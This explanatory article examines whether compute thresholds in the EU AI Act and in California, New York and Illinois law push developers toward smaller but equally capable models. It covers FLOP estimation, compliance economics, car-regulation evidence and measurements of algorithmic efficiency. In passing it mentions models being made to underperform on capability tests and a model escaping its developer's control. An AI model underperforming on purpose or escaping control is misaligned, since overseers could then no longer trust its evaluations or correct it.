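# Compute thresholds in AI law and the incentive to build smaller models that are as dangerous as large ones

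## What compute thresholds are and why AI laws use them

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which an AI model's developer takes on legal duties. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and laws in California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers of models above a threshold have duties that mostly don't apply to those below it, such as assessing the model for dangerous abilities, publishing information about it and reporting serious incidents.

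Legislators based the thresholds on training computation because the models that took the most computation to train have generally been the most capable. The link is loose and changes over time, since developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Some critics argue that a legal threshold gives developers a reason to look for those methods, and so helps bring about small models that are as dangerous as the large ones the law covers.

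### Counting training compute

A developer trains a language model by showing it text and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. Every adjustment takes arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions. Each of these calculations is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

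This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which chipmakers rate in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has covered and a chip's rating to how fast the car can go. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which defends the use of these thresholds, calculates that Nvidia's widely used A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations a second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would therefore take about 53,000 A100s running at full rated speed. A real training run would need more chips or more time, because chips run well below full speed during training.

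There are two usual ways to estimate the total, and the European Commission (2025) includes both in its guidelines for model providers. The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they actually reached. The architecture-based approach starts from the model and its data. For a standard language model it reduces to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes 2 operations, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to correct the parameter takes about twice as many, or 4.

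Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model the company released in 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published both numbers. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and well under half of the American one. The model therefore falls within the EU's presumption of "systemic risk" but outside the definition of a "frontier model" in all three American states. Meta would have needed a model with more than a trillion parameters to exceed 10^26 operations when training on the same text.

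The formula also shows why "model size" in this debate usually means training compute and not parameter count. A developer can halve the parameters, double the training text and use exactly the same compute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces two examples from the EU guidelines that show how much the two measures can differ. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens, as the formula predicts. The other has only 1 billion parameters, about a quarter as many, but its training took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, almost nine times as much compute.

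Heim and Koessler give two further reasons to distrust parameter counts. Some models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a fraction of the parameters work on any given token, so a developer can raise the count a great deal without making the model correspondingly more capable. Developers can also prune a finished model, cutting away parameters with little loss of ability. A legal line based on parameters would be easy to step around. So a "smaller" model, for the purposes of these laws, is one that took less compute to train, even if it has more parameters than a "larger" one. (The formula covers the main training run, and the laws differ somewhat on which other computation they add to it.)

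### Why compute stands in for capability

The case for a compute threshold rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, falls as developers use more compute for training. Over a wide range, loss falls smoothly and roughly follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes a similar fraction of the error that can still be removed. Developers can therefore train several models with little compute, plot the curve and forecast fairly well the loss of a model trained with far more. The forecast assumes that they use the compute sensibly, increasing parameters and data together.

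Loss is a technical score, and real abilities improve less regularly than loss does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3. Smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. At around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the scores jumped well above chance, and they continued to rise with scale. Some researchers think the scoring method produces such jumps, because a test that accepts only exact answers hides gradual improvement. But people often care about exact answers, according to the article. Either way, compute predicts a model's overall strength better than it predicts when the model will acquire a particular skill, and legislators worry about particular skills, such as helping with weapons or hacking.

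The link between capability and risk is weaker still. How much harm a capable model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. Heim and Koessler concede all of this. They call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk" because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and none of these correlations is tight.

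They still defend the threshold as a first filter that picks out, early and with little effort, the few models that deserve a closer look. Tests and risk assessments should then determine what safeguards each of those models needs. Other fields of law use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to assess the systemic risks they create once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a user count is a poor measure of how a platform affects people.

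Compute has some practical advantages for this limited job. It is a single number that a developer can calculate from the model's design or from hardware records. The number is available before release and can be estimated before training starts, because companies plan any run that uses tens of thousands of chips. Capability tests have to wait until there is a model. An early estimate matters if a regulator wants precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model. Outsiders can also check the number, since a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. Capability tests do worse on most of these points. It is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, results vary with the wording of the questions, and a developer could deliberately make a model underperform.

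Cost is another reason to use compute thresholds. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, which they describe as rather optimistic, a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in rented chips and one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. A threshold that high leaves out nearly all universities and start-ups. But the computation a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually comes within reach of smaller organisations even if nobody's methods improve.

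Heim and Koessler favor compute thresholds partly because developers cannot easily evade them. With a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker and presumably less risky model, so getting under the threshold means giving up some of the ability that made the model worth regulating. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms reduce the compute a given ability requires, but regard this as "natural progress rather than active circumvention". Critics dispute that view, because if a threshold leads developers to work harder on better algorithms, some of the progress is a response to the law. Heim and Koessler's reasoning holds for fixed algorithms, but they do not test whether a threshold changes how fast algorithms improve.

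### The legal lines and what they trigger

| Law | Line, in FLOP | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | First duties in January 2027, safety frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in 2025 |

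Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, meaning risk of harm on the scale of the whole Union market. Its provider must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. The same article requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, and the Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

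A lower EU threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this is roughly the compute needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The duties at this level are lighter and concern documentation, transparency and copyright. Training Llama 3.1 405B took several hundred times the threshold amount.

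California's law applies its threshold more mechanically. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "frontier model" is a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and any developer who trains one or starts to train one is a "frontier developer". All frontier developers must publish a basic report with each new frontier model, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Only "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in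 *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

California's act defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a *frontier model* will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, for instance by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction or by escaping its developer's control. A model below the 10^26 threshold therefore cannot pose a catastrophic risk in this legal sense, whatever it is able to do. If such a model is involved in a serious incident, the act encourages but does not require its developer to report it. The legislators acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From 2027, a state department must recommend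 each year whether to update the definitions, but it cannot change them itself.

New York and Illinois copied the two tests, 10^26 operations and $500 million, almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the normal deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the same deadline and also requires a disclosure statement. It adds a yearly audit by an independent firm, the first such requirement in the country according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Neither act includes a power like the EU Commission's to designate a model below the compute threshold.

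The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. A bill before the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would also use the threshold of 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The figure dates back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on returning to office. That order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, how they secured them and what their safety tests had found.

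It also set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so the general threshold would have missed them. Heim and Koessler doubted that a compute threshold suits such tools at all, because data quality matters much more for them and the evidence for scaling laws is limited.

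All of these are thresholds rather than caps. A compute cap is an amount that nobody may exceed, whereas developers may exceed a threshold if they accept the duties that then apply. New York and Illinois come closest to a cap, since from January both will forbid a large frontier developer to develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid the required charge (in New York, a share of the regulator's costs). Once it has filed and paid, the developer may still train as large a model as it likes. This changes incentives considerably, because a developer facing a cap can improve its models only by using compute better, while one facing a threshold can also comply, and will do so whenever compliance costs less than staying small. Evidence about what people do under a hard limit therefore applies only partly to these laws.

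### The argument in three claims

The argument that compute thresholds lead to small but dangerous models combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. The line causes extra efficiency research. Because of the law, developers put more effort into getting ability out of less compute than they otherwise would.
2. The smaller models that result pose risks comparable to those of the models above the line.
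3. These models escape the rules, so that their developers owe few or none of the duties that a model above the line would bring.

The claim about research is causal, and it is the hardest of the claims to establish. Compute is expensive, so a company saves money by using less of it, with or without a legal threshold. Developers were already becoming more efficient before these laws passed, so further gains since then would be weak evidence that the laws had an effect. Measuring that effect would require comparing those gains with what would have happened over the same years without the laws.

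The other two claims do not depend on that comparison. Even if the laws had no effect on research, efficiency gains could still allow models below the threshold to match the capabilities and potential harm of models above it, and their developers could still owe nothing under the American statutes. Singer and Phillips-Robins raise this concern about California's law, writing that efficiency gains could put more capable and riskier models under 10^26, but they do not suggest that the law would cause those gains. A threshold might also prompt a good deal of research without making both of the other claims true, because the resulting models might be less dangerous than the ones they imitate, or the EU Commission might designate them.

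What a legislature should do depends on which of the claims are true. If developers do the research because of the threshold, then raising, lowering or removing it would change what they build. If the research would happen regardless, repealing the threshold would not prevent any small, dangerous models, and it would also free developers of large models from their duties under the law.

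## Whether a legal line gives developers a new reason to train smaller models

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an April 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the American technology policy writer Dean Ball argued that compute thresholds push developers toward efficiency. Companies already try to use less computation because it is expensive, and Ball sees thresholds as working against this trend while also strengthening it. A developer who gets the same results from less computation saves money on chips and, under a threshold, may also escape regulation.

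Ball contrasts compute with company size. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, regulates banks differently according to how much capital they hold. Ball grants that such rules distort what banks do. But companies generally want to grow, so a bank that stays small to avoid regulation gives up something it values. A developer that finds a cheaper way to train the same model makes no such sacrifice. Start-ups, universities and Chinese companies facing US export controls have little compute and must use it efficiently, while OpenAI and Google are so large that tiny efficiency gains can save them millions of dollars.

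Ball's evidence is a list of recent efficiency gains, including a training method said to cut compute use by as much as 10% and a rumoured 80 to 90% reduction in the size of OpenAI's models since their launch. The list shows that companies were already working hard on efficiency, but Ball does not estimate how much a threshold adds to that effort. His starting point, that developers already save money by cutting compute, also weakens his argument somewhat, because the more they save, the less difference a legal duty makes.

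Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports other critics' fear that the state's act creates a "regulatory cliff", with companies keeping their models just under 10^26 operations or arranging their business to keep revenue under $500 million. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that a developer might change how compute is counted without changing the model. For example, a law has to settle whether to count failed training runs or the compute used to generate artificial training data. Each of these questions has several defensible answers, and a company can argue for whichever one puts its model under the line.

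A developer can therefore stay under a threshold without a new training method, either by training a smaller and weaker model or by counting its compute more favourably. It would produce the small, dangerous models that critics fear only if it found a method that gets the planned ability out of a smaller run. Heim and Koessler point out that less compute means less ability if the method stays the same, which is a fairly good answer to the worry about smaller runs. Whether a threshold also makes developers look harder for better methods depends largely on how much money they save by avoiding the duties.

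### Halving a training run to avoid the duties

Take a developer who would train above the line if there were no law. Staying below it pays only if

K > L + R

K is the cost of complying with the duties that apply above the line. L is the value the developer loses by having a less capable model, minus what it saves on compute. R is the cost of any extra efficiency research the developer does to make up for the lost capability.

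The compute bill belongs in L because the developer could have saved that money without the law. It planned the larger run anyway because it expected the additional compute to earn more than it cost. The law would change that plan only if the compliance cost outweighed the expected profit.

If the developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations, halving it would put it just outside the American state laws. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, which assume $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, the full run would cost about $140 million, so halving it would save about $70 million.

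The US Commerce Department estimated how much work companies would need to do to comply with a rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to carry out President Biden's executive order. Every quarter, companies would have had to notify the department of any training runs above 10^26 operations, and any very large computing clusters, that they planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions about security and safety testing. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together, and thought between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds. If a single company did all of that work, at an assumed $200 an hour, it would spend $1 million a year.

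So the compute saving is about 70 times the compliance saving. With the duty in place, halving the run saves the developer $71 million in the first year instead of $70 million. A developer that would not settle for a weaker model to save $70 million is unlikely to do so to save $71 million.

The estimate covers only reporting, but California's act also requires large developers to write and follow a safety framework. By staying below the threshold, though, a company saves only what it would not have spent anyway. According to Brookings, much of the act codifies what the major companies already claim to do, and Anthropic said when it endorsed the bill that the requirements largely matched its own practices. Some compliance costs recur for as long as the model is on sale, while the developer pays for the training run once. But even several million dollars over a model's life would be small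 compared with the cost of compute.

### Which developers a threshold can turn back

How expensive would the duties have to be? A rough answer needs an assumption about what additional compute is worth. Suppose that every doubling of training compute adds the same amount to a model's value. The planned size of the run then reveals how large that amount is, because a sensible developer keeps adding compute until the last operation only just pays for itself. If it does no extra research, its net loss from stopping at the line is

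L = p × [C × ln(C/T) − (C − T)]

where C is the compute it planned to use, T is the threshold, p is the price of one operation and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is the value lost and the second is the compute it no longer has to buy. For the planned run of 2 × 10^26, the developer loses about $97 million in value and saves $70 million on compute, so it is $27 million worse off. The table gives the same calculation for other plans, with a threshold of 10^26 and the same 2024 prices.

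| Planned run, in FLOP | Compute bill saved by stopping at 10^26 | Value lost | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | $7 million | $7.3 million | $0.3 million |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | $35 million | $43 million | $8 million |
| 2 × 10^26 | $70 million | $97 million | $27 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | $280 million | $563 million | $283 million |
| 10^27 | $630 million | $1,612 million | $982 million |

Stopping at the threshold is worthwhile only if compliance would cost at least as much as the net loss from stopping. That loss rises steeply with the size of the planned run, so a threshold mostly affects developers who planned to train just above it. A duty costing $1 million would keep developers under the threshold if they had planned to exceed it by up to about 17%. For the developer in the example, the duty would have to cost $27 million. At $200 an hour, that is 135,000 hours of compliance work,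 27 times what the Commerce Department expected the whole industry to spend in a year.

These illustrations depend heavily on the assumption about value. The loss could be far larger for a company competing to have the best model, and smaller for one whose customers would hardly notice the difference. A higher price for computation would also make stopping at the line more costly. But as computation gets cheaper, the net loss from cutting a run of a given size roughly halves every two years. If compliance costs stay the same, the incentive to stop at the line grows.

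Developers far below the line have nothing to avoid, and those far above it would lose too much by cutting their training runs to get under it. Brookings wrote that no current model reached 10^26 operations and that the figure was several orders of magnitude beyond current training runs. If so, no developer was close enough to the line to stop short of it. But by mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the training compute of AI models, had estimated that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations. By the formula above, a developer planning a run of that size would lose roughly $240 million by cutting it to 10^26.

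A company that has already trained one model above the line also has less to gain by keeping the next one below it. In California it is already a frontier developer, and if it is large, it already needs a safety framework. Keeping the second model smaller mainly lets it avoid the report that the act requires with each new frontier model. Developers with revenue under $500 million also have less to avoid, because they have only the lighter duties. The incentive is probably strongest for a large company that has never crossed the line and is planning a model slightly above it.

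The EU's threshold is more likely to change what developers do. It is ten times lower, so the compute at stake is worth a tenth as much. Cutting a planned run from 2 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP would leave the developer about $2.7 million worse off, and the duties it would avoid go well beyond reporting. A compliance cost of only $1 million could persuade even developers who had planned to exceed the threshold by nearly 60% to stay below it. That would not guarantee that they avoid the duties, though, because the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as subject to them.

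More developers are also reaching the EU line of 10^25 operations. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. As leading developers move far above the line, those near it will increasingly be smaller companies, for which a fixed compliance cost is a larger share of the budget.

### When the line adds to the reward for efficiency research

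A developer that stops adding training compute at the legal threshold and changes nothing else ends up with a weaker model, as the law's defenders would expect. Ball's argument holds only if the developer does additional research, and whether it has a reason to do that research depends on what it wants from the model.

Suppose a company wants the most capable model it can afford, and its researchers find a method that doubles what it gets from each operation. A run of 10^26 operations can now match the model it had planned to train with 2 × 10^26, but the method improves the larger run as well. If each doubling of compute adds the same value, the company gives up just as much by stopping at the threshold as it did before. The threshold therefore adds nothing to the method's value to the company, which is already large.

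The situation is different for a company that needs only a certain level of ability, perhaps because its product already does everything customers will pay for. If it can reach that level with 10^26 operations instead of 2 × 10^26, it saves $70 million on compute and avoids the compliance cost. As Ball says, the threshold does increase the company's reward for research. If compliance costs $1 million, the increase is about 1.4%.

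The research costs money and may fail. An additional reward of 1.4% would change the company's decision only for projects that were almost worth doing already. A large company can use a new method on many models, which makes the research more attractive, but most of that gain again comes from saving compute.

### Licences, liability and delay

The result changes if the duties are expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of possible duties, from publishing information about risky activities to supervision like that of nuclear power stations, with a licence for each site and continuous inspections. *Certified Safe* (2024) examines a system in which a regulator would have to certify models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

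Delay could be the largest cost of such a system. A company at California's revenue threshold takes in $500 million a year, or $125 million a quarter. If approval took three months and the delay cost the company a fifth of a quarter's revenue, it would lose $25 million. That is nearly enough to make the developer planning a run of 2 × 10^26 operations stop at the compute threshold instead. If the company lost the whole quarter's revenue, developers planning runs of up to about 3.4 × 10^26 operations would do better to stop at the compute threshold.

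Efficiency research would also become more valuable. For the company that needs only a fixed level of ability, halving the compute would save $70 million on chips and avoid $125 million in lost revenue, a total almost three times the saving on chips alone. Under a rule like that, Ball's mechanism could strongly influence research budgets.

*Certified Safe* warns that if the threshold stays fixed while compute gets cheaper, many more companies will need certification, and the extra work could make approvals slower and less reliable. Longer waits would give developers more reason to stay below the threshold.

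The cost of liability is harder to estimate. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of models above 10^26 operations to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state could have sued them for damages if they failed. For example, a 1% chance of paying $500 million has an expected cost of $5 million. But Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American common law already imposes a duty of reasonable care. A developer who stayed below the line would have escaped only what the bill added to that duty, so its incentive to do so would have been smaller than the full expected cost.

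Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter. The duties it triggers can then be fairly cheap to meet, in which case developers gain little by staying under the line. The American state laws mostly fit that advice, because they largely require publication and reporting.

A legislature could also remove the incentive to train smaller models by applying the duties to every model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* objects that developers would then have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that almost certainly pose no serious risk. Many start-ups, unlike the largest companies, could not afford these tests. Any rule that spares small developers needs a cutoff, and some developers will be close to it.

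### What companies do near a line in other fields

Many laws set different requirements above a certain size, and economists have measured how companies respond. Japan's fuel-economy rules are an unusually clear example. Every car has a target for the distance it should travel on a litre of fuel, and the target drops in steps as the car gets heavier. Companies have to comply on average across the cars they sell, but each car's weight determines the target that goes into that average. A manufacturer can therefore get an easier target by adding weight to a car that is slightly too light for the next step.

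*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) examined all new cars on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. Without the steps, the number of versions should vary smoothly with weight. The paper found more than twice as many versions at each step as at the weights around it. After the government introduced new steps in 2009, cars clustered at those.

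To estimate how many cars there would have been at each weight without the steps, the two economists sorted the cars into 10-kilogram bins and fitted a smooth curve to the bins away from the steps. Cars that manufacturers moved up to a step are missing from the lower weights, so the economists raised the curve there until its total matched the actual number of cars. They assumed that no car had moved up by more than one step, which probably makes the result an underestimate. They estimated that manufacturers had made about 10% of cars heavier, by 110 kilograms on average.

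The companies added weight instead of improving their designs. Extra weight makes a car burn more fuel, which defeats the purpose of the rule. Heavier cars are also more dangerous to people outside them, and Ito and Sallee estimate the resulting harm at roughly $1 billion a year. The published version of the study compares the weight steps with a single target for all cars. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018), a summary from the University of Chicago, reports that the steps cost twice as much as a single target would if companies could trade credits for exceeding it. Without trading, the steps were cheaper.

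The Japanese case shows that companies can respond to a legal line very precisely. It also fits the prediction that those near the line respond most, since 110 kilograms is only about 8% of an average car's weight in these data. But a manufacturer can add some weight to a car without spoiling what the customer pays for, whereas cutting a model's training compute makes the model less capable unless the developer has found a better method.

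In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) fitted an economic model to data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate how large and how productive firms would have been without these laws. The laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. This estimate does not show whether firms that stayed below 50 employees because of the laws found better ways to work.

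An employment threshold like the French one could discourage invention. A firm with 49 employees that develops a successful product may have to hire more people to make it, and would then come under the additional laws. A compute threshold does not discourage invention in this way, because a better training method does not raise the compute count. Evidence about innovation near an employment threshold would therefore be a poor guide to what AI developers do.

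Research that Ito and Sallee cite is mixed on whether companies shrink to avoid rules. One study found that American livestock farms had reduced their operations to stay under a size limit in federal regulation, and another found suggestive evidence that companies had done the same to avoid a securities law. A third study, of air-pollution rules that exempt small plants, found that firms moved to counties where the rules did not apply, but found no sign that they changed their size. So companies sometimes give up growth for lighter regulation, although Ball is right that most want to get bigger.

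None of these cases shows a legal line producing better technology, though Ito and Sallee report an argument for how a rule could. A car maker facing a single fuel-economy target can meet it by selling smaller cars or by improving its engineering. Defenders of the Japanese type of rule say it makes selling smaller cars less useful for compliance, which leaves better engineering. A compute threshold leaves developers several options, and the simplest is to accept the legal duties. A compute cap or a shortage of chips would remove that option and might affect research more than a threshold does.

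*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state, recommends thresholds that officials can easily update as the technology changes. The Japanese evidence suggests that updating a threshold does not stop companies from clustering at it, since the car makers moved to the new steps. Frequent changes might still discourage a developer from planning a long research programme around one threshold.

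### Looking for a pile-up of AI models

The method Ito and Sallee used for cars would also work for AI models in principle. A researcher would count models by training compute, fit a smooth curve to the counts away from 10^25 and 10^26, and check for more models than the curve implies just below each line and fewer just above. If the laws cause this pattern, it should appear only after them, and it should be stronger among developers who owe the duties than among those who don't sell where the laws apply.

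A clear pile-up of models just below the line would show that developers respond to it, but it would not prove Ball's argument, because they might be training weaker models or counting compute differently. The researcher would also need to check whether capability per unit of compute had risen more for models just below the line than for other models. If efficiency had improved equally everywhere, the threshold would probably not be the cause.

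No published study appears to have run this test on AI models, and there was little data to run it on. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 contains 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, and Epoch could not confidently rule out another 22. Six of the 33 have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, where there should be a gap if developers were keeping models just below the line. But the list dates from before the EU's duties began to apply in August 2025, so those developers had less reason to stop short. There are even fewer models near the American line, with only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 estimated to be above 10^26.

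The Japanese data recorded each car's weight to the nearest 10 kilograms, but most leading AI developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI often has to infer it from how well a model does on standard tests. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations could easily be estimated at 1.8 × 10^25. Errors that large would hide a cluster of models within 20% of the line.

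Whether a model on the list reaches the EU threshold can depend on a single judgement. Inflection said that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 operations by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, below the threshold. Epoch instead assumed that the model had used at least as much compute as its less able predecessor, for which Inflection had reported 10^25 operations, and so placed it at the threshold.

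Test scores are an especially misleading guide to compute for efficiently trained models, because Epoch's method assumes that a model with high scores took a lot of compute to train. If a developer reached the same scores with less compute, the method would overestimate the amount used and might place the model above the line. Epoch gave this as a reason for not estimating the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores, since that model came out later than others on the list and had probably benefited from better algorithms. A researcher who relied on such estimates could miss the efficient below-threshold models that Ball's argument predicts.

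Developers' own figures would help, but they raise other problems. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, that would let developers leave repeated computations and abandoned branches of a training run out of the total. The article argues that developers could then omit a substantial part of their development work. Two companies could therefore report different totals for the same work. Developers just below a legal threshold also have more reason to publish their figures than those just above it, so a cluster of published figures just below the threshold might reflect who chose to publish.

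Developers may also have stopped short of very large training runs for reasons unrelated to the law. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points to limited computing capacity and to the rise of reasoning training, which improves a model after its main training run and for a time gave comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. Both could leave fewer models above 10^26 than the earlier trend would suggest, even without a legal threshold. To separate these causes from the law's effect, a researcher would need accurate compute figures for models on both sides of the line. The EU's duty to notify the Commission covers models above its line, but models kept small to avoid the law would cluster below it.

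## How algorithmic efficiency lowers the compute a capability needs

The training compute needed for a given level of performance was falling long before any law set a compute threshold. The usual estimate, based on models released between 2012 and 2023, is that it falls by a factor of three every year. Newer estimates of the yearly factor range from about 1.6 to 60. Any research that a threshold prompts would add to this trend.

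### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If methods have become three times as efficient since 2024, a training run of 10^25 operations now produces a model as capable as a run of 3 × 10^25 would have produced in 2024, so its effective compute is 3 × 10^25. The laws count only the 10^25 operations the chips performed.

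The same gain can be expressed as a fall in what a fixed capability requires:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

If a capability needs C0 FLOP when a developer first reaches it, and efficiency gains divide that requirement by g each year, then after t years it needs C(t) = C0 / g^t FLOP. With g = 3, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP needs 10^25 after about 2.1 years, because 3^2.1 is roughly 10. The requirement falls to a threshold T after ln(C0/T) / ln(g) years.

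Training Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, another developer could match Grok-3 with fewer than 10^26 operations about 17 months later, or about 8 months later if efficiency grows tenfold each year.

The formula assumes that g is the same every year and for runs of every size. Researchers' estimates of g differ widely, and there is good evidence that it depends on the size of the run.

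### How researchers measure the gain

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose prediction errors on standard texts were known, and started from a common form of the scaling law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other letters are constants to be estimated. The researchers then assumed that the contribution of each parameter and each token grows at a constant rate over time, and estimated the rates that best fit the data. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3.

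This fit treats all developers in a given year as equally good. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how that can distort the result. The estimate is too low if the developers with the best methods also use the most data, and too high if good methods let them get by with less. Experiments had put the exponent β at about 0.37, while the 2024 fit put it at about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is divided by β, so by a rough calculation it could be nine times too high, and a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13%. Whitfill warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, but Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, has called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

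A second approach uses scores on tests of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much additional compute helps, and b represents the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation shared a training recipe. They then measured how fast b rose among the most capable models. The yearly gain is e^(yearly rise in b / k), or e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

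Small changes in k change that result a lot. Using only Llama 2 gives a gain of 4 times a year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different. Across the three generations, the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, used a simpler method. For each level on a combined test score, he took the models that reached it with less compute than any before them and drew a line through their compute plotted against release date. The compute needed to reach a given level typically fell by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average across levels gave a factor of nearly 60. As a check, he compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the compute and scored higher on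 the tests.

Researchers can also run experiments, changing one part of the training method at a time and measuring how much compute each version needs to reach the same loss. The ratio of the old version's compute to the new one's is called the compute-equivalent gain. If the old version needs 2 × 10^18 operations and the new one needs 10^18, the gain is 2. Developers use much the same test to decide what goes into their next model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing every proposed change on a "ladder" of increasingly large models and keeping only the changes that saved compute reliably across the ladder.

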